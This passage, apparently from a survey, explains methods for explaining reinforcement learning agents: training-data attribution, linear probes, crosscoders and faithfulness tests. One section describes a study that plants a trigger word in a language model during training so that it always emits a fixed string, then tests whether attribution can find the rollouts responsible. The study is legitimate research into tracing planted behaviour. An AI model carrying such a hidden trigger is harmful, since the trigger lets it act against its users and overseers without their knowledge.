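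Suppose a PPO version of the robot takes each route half the time on a wet floor, its critic values that state at 2.75, and a single weight shifts probability between the routes. When the target is the log-probability of taking the long route, the fall scores +6.2, each successful short trip −1.3, and a trip on the long route +0.6. The fall pushed the policy hardest towards the long route, but its score doesn't show which route the robot would have ended up taking if the fall hadn't been in its training data.

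Hu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including grid games, a driving simulator and a two-legged robot. In FrozenLake, a grid game with holes in the ice, they simulated what followed from each action and compared it with the advantage estimate used in training. Many of the most harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign, so training on them made poor moves more likely or good moves less likely.

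In the driving simulator, the researchers tracked how a car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the top-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, most of them came from similar tailgating situations. Near the end of training, the scores were close to zero and mostly noise, so an analyst who examines only the last buffer may find nothing useful.

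To test the scores, Hu and colleagues took a single round of training, removed the records with negative scores for return, and repeated the round from the same starting weights. The agent's return improved. When they filtered every round this way, the agent needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO, while removing records at random made training worse. Calculating the scores added very little time. These tests show that the method can find harmful data, but because they measured return, they are weaker evidence for its explanations of single actions. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

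### Following a record over several rounds

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in Lunar Lander that looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. They therefore aim to estimate how much a target would change if training were rerun without one use of a record, with all later updates and data changing in response.

RL-IF estimates this without retraining by tracking Δ, the shift in the network's weights that results from leaving the record out. At first,

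Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

where η is the learning rate, b is the number of records in a batch and ℓ is the training loss. In each later round, every update changes the shift:

Δ_new = A Δ + B Δ_start

A describes what Liu and colleagues call the optimisation effect, which is how the same later data would have moved the slightly different weights. B describes the sampling effect, which comes from the different data the changed policy would have collected. Δ_start is the shift at the beginning of the round, when the agent collected that round's data. The estimated influence is the final Δ multiplied by the gradient of the target. Setting B to zero approximates a replay.

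To test the estimates, the researchers removed groups of records, retrained for two consecutive rounds with newly collected data, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The table gives the rank correlations for two simulated walking robots. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted effects were in the same order as the real ones.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
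| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than gradient similarity, but correlations of about 0.2 are low, so its ranking is only a rough guide to which records matter. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, but two rounds leave little time for changes in the data to build up. The delivery robot may need several new trips before it returns to the long route. RL-IF also assumes that the result changes smoothly with the weights, which isn't true of a robot that switches routes as soon as one estimate passes another. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays relatively small if the learning rate keeps falling and certain smoothness conditions hold, but they warn that it may matter more elsewhere.

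They also used the version without the sampling effect to filter training data. They trained on each window of up to five rounds, scored its records, and then trained again without the worst ones. On six tasks, agents trained this way needed 45% to 75% of the usual data to reach the same performance. Because of the extra scoring and training, they took 64% to 116% of the usual time.

### Replaying a log without the penalties

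An analyst can avoid approximation if the agent stores its action values in a table. Irfan and colleagues reproduce a driving agent's trained table exactly by replaying its log. They compare two edits to that log, one that skips an update and one that keeps the update but removes the penalty for what went wrong.

Without the penalty of 20, the delivery robot's fall would return −2 and Short would average 5.5, slightly more than Long, so removing the penalty is enough to change the route on this log. Leaving the fall out of the log raises Short's average by 7.5, of which 5 points come from the penalty and 2.5 from the lost delivery. But the robot fell only once in four trips, and the true rate is 40%. At that rate, Short would average 4 without penalties, and the robot would still avoid it.

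Irfan and colleagues trained their agent in six stages in a driving simulator. They defined a bad experience as an update that involves a collision, leaving the road or a lesser hazard such as touching the edge of the lane. They tested each version of the agent from 40 starting positions. The table shows how often each version reached the goal in the three stages where the edits made a clear difference.

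| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two of these stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. A dangerous move can still earn reward for progress along the route, so the agent may learn to favour it if the log contains the move but not the penalty. In the full task, bad experiences made up 22% of the updates. The researchers didn't test skipping an equal number of ordinary updates, so part of the drop may come from the amount of data they edited.

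For single decisions, they looked at 47 moments shortly before one of the edited agents failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would make the original agent act like the failing one. They found such a group in 46 cases, usually containing only one or a few experiences.

At one junction, for example, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. It valued steering left 6.14 points higher than going straight, which had taken it off the road in training episode 435. Skipping that one experience reversed the preference, so that the agent valued going straight 1.49 points higher. Removing only the penalty from that experience reduced the preference for steering left to 0.48 points. A developer can look up episode 435 and check whether it was a fair test of going straight.

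Other results make these explanations look less reliable. Many of the agent's decisions in the full task were close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the best two actions, so a small edit could reverse them. Skipping ordinary experiences of the alternative action also changed the choice in 6 of 26 cases. In nine test drives, the original agent took over from a failing one at the moment in question. It reached the goal three times with its full table and never without the experiences named in the explanation, but in the other six drives it took over too late to recover.

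Skipping updates can also produce artefacts. In a small cliff-walking task, skipping every update from a fall left the value of stepping off the cliff at its initial 0, compared with −109 in the trained table, so the agent walked off. Exact replay has worked only for tables so far, but researchers could use its results to check approximate methods before applying them to neural networks.

Rege recommends specifying three things before comparing attribution methods: what the analyst removes, what happens to the later data, and which result they measure. The methods above differ on all three.

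| Method | What the analyst removes | Later data | Result | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | One transition | Fixed data set | Estimated value of a policy | One formula per transition |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories | Fixed data set | Action in one state | One training run per cluster |
| Hu and colleagues | One record's contribution to a round | Not considered | Probability of an action, or return | One gradient per record |
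| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record | Respond, in the full version | Return of the final policy | Calculations for every later update |
| Irfan and colleagues | Updates, or only their penalties | Fixed log | Action, or success rate | One replay per group of updates |

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

These methods are hard to check on an ordinary agent because nobody knows which records taught it a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) plants a behaviour and uses software called BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution can find its source. The study covers one language model with 1.5 billion parameters and three training runs with different random seeds.

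The planted behaviour is to answer any prompt containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first learned this connection from ten examples. It then trained for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. During the first 200 steps, half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the answers that received the bonus.

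An earlier, similar experiment gives some evidence that these answers strengthened the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference. But the bonus applied throughout training in that experiment, and Nautiyal didn't repeat the check for the main runs.

| Test | Ranking or target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
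|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the steps (precision, chance about 0.09) | Gradient similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| | Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Ranking answers to one prompt (chance 0.5) | Gradient similarity | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| | Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Matching single tokens (cosine, no relation 0) | Target from real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
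| | Constructed target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The first test ranked training steps by how well their gradients matched the behaviour. About 40% of the top-ranked answers had received the bonus, more than four times the share expected by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well, with a precision of 0.385 to 0.422 compared with 0.383 to 0.421 for gradient similarity.

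This happened because GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8 therefore have the same effect as 0, 0, 0 and 80, while a group of equal rewards has no effect. The bonus created differences within groups, which produced larger gradients. Both rankings had found the steps in which the model learned something, but had not identified the answers that taught it to write QZXBT. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance, because all the answers in a step shared one recorded gradient. A ranking restricted to a recent buffer, modelled on Hu and colleagues' approach, found none of the answers that taught the behaviour, since they all came from early in training.

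Telling answers apart requires a separate gradient for each. The training log stored the answers as hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a checkpoint saved at step 100. The second test therefore scored these new answers rather than the ones that trained the model, and measured whether a method ranks answers with QZXBT above answers to the same prompt without it.

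Differences in fluency make this test harder to interpret. By step 100, 82% to 93% of the new answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model and had a low average token probability. On seed 2, ranking answers by that probability alone placed an answer with QZXBT above one without it 72% of the time, compared with 67% when ranking by gradient similarity.

The table gives the results after correcting for fluency. Gradient size separated the answers on seed 0, gradient similarity on seed 1, and both on seed 2. Even this pattern depends on which answers were generated. With a new set of answers from the seed 1 checkpoint, the score for gradient similarity fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A confidence interval calculated from a single set of answers doesn't account for this variation.

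One signal held on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT token resembled a target calculated from places where the token occurred in real answers, but not one calculated by adding the token to the start of an answer. Scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers, where a few relevant tokens may be lost among the rest. But both gradients in the successful comparison come from the same token in similar contexts, so some resemblance is expected, and it doesn't show which answers taught the behaviour. Nautiyal presents the result as a lead rather than a validated method.

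A planted word is also an easy case, because searching the training answers for QZXBT and checking their rewards would identify nearly all the right ones without computing any gradients. Attribution would be more useful for a behaviour such as flattery, which has no fixed wording, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work for such behaviour.

### A procedure for tracing a behaviour

Nautiyal gives a checklist of controls for attribution studies. Together with the distinction between replaying and rerunning, it suggests the following procedure for an analyst:

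1. Write down what to remove, whether the later data may change, and which result to measure. "Would the robot still take the long route if it trained again without this fall?" is specific enough.
2. Try a simple search first. A list of the robot's falls or a text search through a model's answers may be enough to find the likely records.
3. Check that the records are complete and come from a single run. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed from an earlier attempt and mixed the checkpoints of both.
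4. Check that the stored gradients cover the relevant weights. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 values, which covered about 43 words or word fragments and left out the planted ones. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient.
5. Calculate the chance score and the best possible score before choosing a threshold. With one gradient per step, a perfect ranking of the steps in which the model learned could have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58, when chance was already 0.43 to 0.47.
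6. Build the target from real examples of the behaviour, in the context where it occurs.
7. Compare the method with random rankings, gradient size and, for language models, fluency. If one of these does equally well, the result is no evidence that the method has traced the behaviour.
8. Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and, if the test uses generated answers, several sets of them.
9. Retrain without the records that the method names, and separately without the same number of randomly chosen records. Let each new agent collect its own data if the question is about a rerun.

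The last step takes the most compute. With three seeds, it requires six extra training runs. An analyst who can't do these runs can still report which records pushed the agent towards the behaviour, but can't claim that the agent would have behaved differently without those records.

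## Reading internal representations during and after training

Training-data attribution can identify the records that made the delivery robot more likely to take the long route, but not what its network learned from them. To investigate that, an analyst can study the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for one input. The standard tool is a linear probe, a small model trained to predict from the activations whether, for example, the floor is wet. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but only a further experiment can show that the policy uses it.

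### How a linear probe works

For one concept and one layer of the network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect activations. The analyst runs the agent on many observations and saves the layer's activations, h, for each one.
2. Label the concept. A simulator or a written rule supplies the correct label for each observation.
3. Fit the probe. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe is p = σ(w · h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that best match the labels.
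4. Compare the probe with controls on new data. One control reads the raw observation instead of the activations, and another learns random labels.
5. Intervene. During a run, the analyst replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the agent acts as if the concept were true.

The controls matter because a high score can have a trivial cause. The robot's floor sensor is part of its input, so a probe could read "wet" from the input alone, and finding it again in a later layer is weak evidence of what the network computes. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because a probe that always answers "dry" is right on the 80% of trips when the floor is dry. Researchers often use the macro F1 score instead, which gives that probe 0.44. Macro F1 averages over the classes and is high only if the probe finds most cases of each class with few false alarms.

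A probe may be able to read information that the policy does not use. Suppose the robot's last hidden layer has three activations, each either 0 or 1. h₁ is 1 if the floor is wet, h₂ is 1 if the battery is low, and h₃ is 1 if the lamp is on. The policy takes Long when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.6, which gives the right route in all four conditions. A probe can read the lamp's state perfectly from h₃, but changing h₃ never changes the route.

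The probe may find the wrong direction even for a concept the policy uses. On the robot's trips, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so a probe for the wet floor might split its weight between them, with w = (0.5, 0, 0.5). Adding w on a dry floor with a full battery raises h₁ only to 0.5, and the robot still takes Short, but adding 2w raises h₁ to 1 and the robot switches. An analyst who tried only w would wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the floor.

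A failed probe isn't proof of absence either, because the network may encode the concept in a way that no weighted sum can read.

### Chess concepts across AlphaZero's training

Applying the same probe to successive checkpoints shows when a concept becomes readable. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates the result of the game, and a search procedure uses both to choose a move. The study covers only the network.

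The researchers took their concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores features such as king safety and mobility, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They computed the labels for positions from 100,000 human games. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's accuracy came from the network. Each of the network's 20 blocks has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes' weights to make each probe rely on only a few. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers.

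They also asked which concepts predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result, v. For each checkpoint, they fitted

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c lists the values of the concepts in a position and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weights show how closely the estimate follows each concept at that point in training.

| Training step (of 1,000,000) | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) begins to predict AlphaZero's estimate |
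| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts start to improve; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the estimate |
| 64,000 | From the tenth block, a probe predicts Stockfish's total score with r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | That probe stops improving; the weights of the pieces approach their conventional values |

An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

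Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results, and his assessment supports this order. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

Probe results depend on the layer as well as the checkpoint. Probes for an opponent's threat of checkmate became more accurate in later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. Probes for threats in general were most accurate in an early block and much worse in later ones. The network may use that information and then discard it, so an analyst who examined only the last layer would miss it.

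A probe's errors can also be informative. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong, it favoured White too much in 12, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately, so the errors reflected a difference between the two programs.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Chess concepts are also hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play.

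### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Interventions are easier in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained without a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. They counted it as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated their consequences and used them to choose its actions.

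The agent's recurrent memory has three layers, each with the same 8 by 8 layout as the board and 32 numbers per square. For every square, the researchers probed this memory for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so the current board doesn't contain them.

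Each probe had only 160 weights and read the 32 numbers for one square. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board. Together, the memory probes' predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour better.

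Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these paths by building levels with a short and a long solution and trying to make it take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each type.

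| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results of using random vectors to change the agent's route varied so much that, in each layer, at least one of the five random sets must have worked more than half the time. Almost any disturbance to the short route may make the agent avoid it. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because the probes' vectors worked on four in five levels and the random ones hardly ever did.

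Bush and colleagues also examined a checkpoint after every million steps of early training. The agent began to benefit from extra waiting time around when the probes became accurate, as one would expect if it used that time to improve its plans.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked inside another agent with the same design and found that they didn't need probes. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and labelled 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

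They first erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

They then changed the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared this with using probes.

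| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the agent's next action (two groups) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels for the next action feed almost directly into the choice, so their high scores are weak evidence of planning. Comparing the movement channels with the probes is more useful. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes score lower because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as the robot's probe did with the lamp. The agent-movement channels score lower than the box channels because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, during which the agent-movement channels have no effect.

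After locating the plan, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights extend a path by one square in its current direction, and others make it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

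The path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to its target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, which may explain why training produced this mechanism, but it doesn't compare step costs when it chooses. "It took the shorter route to save steps" would therefore be an inaccurate explanation of its choice.

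When an analyst doesn't know which concepts to probe for, plotting the agent's memory can suggest some. DRLViz, a tool that Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf presented in 2019, shows a recurrent agent's memory as a heat map, with time along one axis and memory elements along the other. The analyst can sort and filter the elements and compare them with what the agent saw and where it went. An element that changes when the agent picks up a blue key, and stays changed until the agent reaches the lock, might store the key's colour. The plot shows only a correlation, so the analyst would still have to change that element and see whether the agent goes to a different lock.

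### Varied training and readable features

Varying an agent's training environment may make its internal features easier to read. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as features for objects, if and only if its training varies enough in that respect. They reason that a network can memorise a few situations but has to learn general features to handle many.

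Their agent played CoinRun, a video game where it has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and saws. The game generates new layouts from the same small set of objects. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the researchers found features for objects such as coins and saws. To check the saw feature, they edited the weights to block it. The share of levels the agent failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and failures from other causes hardly changed. When the saws were invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels this way, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them.

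To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on different numbers of levels and had two researchers judge whether the features made sense. The table shows their judgements, averaged over two agents for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
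| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The overall trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

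A later analysis, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, used unlimited generated levels for a different game, but only because its small network wouldn't learn the game otherwise. The analysis didn't compare the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels, so it doesn't test the hypothesis.

Varied training is still a reasonable choice for a team that wants an explainable agent, since it also helps the agent cope with new situations. The delivery robot's team could switch the lamp on and off at random during training, so that the lamp would no longer match the floor and a probe could tell the two apart.

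### Which weights change in a language model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already been trained on large amounts of text. An analyst can therefore compare the network before and after this training, which isn't possible for an agent that starts from random weights. The comparison shows what changed in the network, but not which training answers caused the changes.

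In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Training with rewards or preferences left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

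They then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that full training had changed. For the two algorithms they tried, 94.0% and 90.5% of the resulting weights matched those from full training, and the models did at least as well on the tests.

Some weights appear unchanged partly because of how the computer stores numbers. These models use the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 1, the next larger value it can store is about 0.008 away, so an update smaller than 0.004 is lost to rounding. Near 0.01, the gap is only 0.00006. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

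Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that even with such a copy, more than 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed the same at each step. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), rounding makes the pattern more visible but doesn't cause it, because reinforcement learning favours certain weights.

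Researchers disagree about where the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over nearly all layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most are in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights (about 60% overlap, compared with 37% expected by chance). *Sparsity Curse* found that different models' updates didn't share common directions. These last two findings could both be true, since two runs can change the same weights in different directions. Either way, a list of changed weights doesn't describe what the model learned.

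### Comparing features before and after

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. It is a separate network that takes in both models' activations for the same text and has to reconstruct them from a small number of active features. Each feature k has one output vector per model, d_base and d_RL, and their sizes show which model the feature belongs to:

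share of k = ‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means only the model trained by reinforcement learning has it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained both versions from the same base model and data, once with Qwen3-4B and once with Qwen2.5-7B. Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features that soon stabilised, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

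They then looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning on one kind of problem helps with others. For each task, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and picked out the features that were more active in the trained model. They kept only the features picked out for every task. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and strengthening them made the base model better.

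These interventions are evidence that the features matter, but not that they carry out reasoning. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for questions with five options, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. The larger model scored 77.6% before reinforcement learning and 76.1% after. Some of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from answering in the expected format, and the selected features could be responsible for that.

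The comparison also isolates the effect of reinforcement learning only if the two models differ in nothing else. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to find features that influence when a reasoning model writes "wait". That model had learned from another model's written answers, so comparing it with its base model doesn't show what reinforcement learning changes.

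### Steering with the difference

Steering tests a feature by strengthening it while the model runs. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools. Their crosscoder reserves some features for the base model, some for the trained model and some for both. To steer the trained model, they replaced its activations h with

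h + (α − 1) f d

where f is the feature's current activation and d is its output vector. With α = 1, nothing changes.

Strengthening one feature with α = 32 raised the share of answers that named a valid tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With an ordinary crosscoder, which has no reserved features, strengthening two features raised the share by 57.5 points, and the largest gain, 70 points, required 33 features. The test used only 40 prompts, and these figures probably overstate the effect because they are the best results from many combinations of features and strengths.

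The crosscoder also changed the model's behaviour. Before any steering, the trained model named a valid tool on 19% of prompts. Replacing its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to an average of 50.1% across 48 crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction removes noise. Even if it does, the reconstruction is not an accurate copy of the activations, because it changes the model's success rate by 31 points.

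Steering at this strength also pushes the model far outside its normal range, since it adds 31 times the feature's usual contribution. The result shows that the feature can produce tool calls, but not that the model normally depends on it. Setting α to 0 tests that dependence directly by removing the feature. Steering with a random vector of the same size, as in the Sokoban study, is another useful control. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, but they can't serve as a control because the crosscoder's design prevents them from changing the trained model.

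### Examining the reward model separately

If a reward model scored the answers during training, the analyst should examine it separately from the policy, because the policy doesn't necessarily learn every preference the reward model has. Suppose a reward model adds a point to any answer with a bulleted list, and training uses GRPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the policy can learn to favor lists from the extra point only if some of those answers have lists and others don't.

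To find such preferences, the analyst can write pairs of answers that differ in one respect and compare their scores. To search more broadly, the analyst could use regression to predict the score from a list of qualities, as McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate from chess concepts. But regression finds correlations, so if longer answers also tend to be more accurate, a preference for accuracy may be mistaken for a preference for length. Only pairs edited to change one quality and not the other would separate the two.

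The analyst then measures how often the policy shows the same quality, such as using lists, before and after training. If lists were just as common in the base model's answers, the reward model's preference did not produce them. Some training runs use a program instead of a reward model to check the answers, and the analyst can read the program's rules directly.

### Cost, labels and single networks

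Fitting a linear probe takes very little computing, but collecting the activations may take a lot of computing and storage. Storing one AlphaZero block's activations for 100,000 positions, at four bytes each, takes 6.6 GB, and storing all 20 blocks takes 131 GB per checkpoint. Recomputing the activations when needed saves this space but requires keeping the checkpoints. Interventions require an agent that can still run, and studying their effects on behaviour over many steps also requires a simulator.

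Human time can be a bigger constraint. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand and still couldn't label 21 of them. The crosscoders in the tool-use study had 8,192 or 16,384 features for a single layer, so labelling them all by hand would be impractical.

A probe also finds only what the analyst thought to look for. Someone who probed the box-carrying robot for "holding a box" and "distance to the goal" might find both and never notice that it always fetches boxes one at a time. The labels can be debatable too. A low score for "threats" in AlphaZero could mean that the network doesn't represent threats, or that it values them differently from Stockfish. Crosscoders don't need labels to find features, but someone still has to decide what each feature means.

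Many of these results come from one network or a few. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their main findings on four more Sokoban agents, while Shportko and colleagues studied a single pair of models. In a second AlphaZero run, chess concepts developed much as they had in the first. But McGrath and colleagues found that four runs differed in their preferred reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two preferred to move a knight (93% and 89% probability) and two a pawn (89% and 86%), so an explanation of why AlphaZero moves the knight would be wrong for half of the runs.

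## Checking that an explanation is true of the agent

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the agent. People can find an explanation convincing even when it is unfaithful. An analyst can test faithfulness without recruiting participants. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so the analyst can skip the later ones if an explanation fails early.

### Randomising the network's weights

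An explanation of what an agent has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the input, and drew a new saliency map after each step.

Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network's weights changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

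Judging this test requires comparing the scores numerically as well as looking at the maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients between a baseline image and the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. Because of this multiplication, the shape of a bird in the real image stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the old signed scores and the new ones fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

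In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the test to five methods that hide parts of the screen, using DQN agents for four games and 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps depended strongly on the weights, but those from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the action.

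Hiding patches in black instead of blurring them didn't help. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all the actions helped a lot, which supports the objection Puri and colleagues raised against the original score. LIME also did badly on one of three similarity measures, but this was probably an artefact. LIME divides a given screen into the same regions for every network, and the measure is sensitive to the borders between them.

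The test detects only explanations that don't depend on the network's weights. The attribution of 4.2 for the delivery robot's lamp was calculated from the robot's own action values, so it would change with the weights and pass the test.

### Removing and restoring features

A deletion test hides the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the agent's output changes. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the features in order of rank. In both tests, the analyst should measure the return as well as the action, because many changes of action do not lower the return.

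Suppose one of the robot's sensors sticks at a single reading for all trips, while the real floor and battery vary as usual.

| Stuck reading | Trips on which the route changes | Average return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Floor always dry | 18% | 1.62 |
| Floor always wet | 72% | 1.08 |
| Battery always full | 2% | 0.12 |
| Battery always low | 18% | 1.62 |
| Lamp always on or always off | 0% | 0 |

Fixing the lamp reading at either value has no effect. The result for the battery depends entirely on the replacement value. Replacing its readings with zeros makes the battery look almost irrelevant if the software stores a full battery as 0, but as important as the floor if it stores a low battery as 0. The two measures can also disagree. A floor sensor stuck at "wet" changes four times as many routes as one stuck at "dry", but reduces performance less.

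Removing one feature at a time can miss a cause. When the floor is dry and the battery is low, the robot still takes the short route if only one of those readings is changed. Changing both readings makes it take the long route, and its expected return drops from 6.5 to −10.

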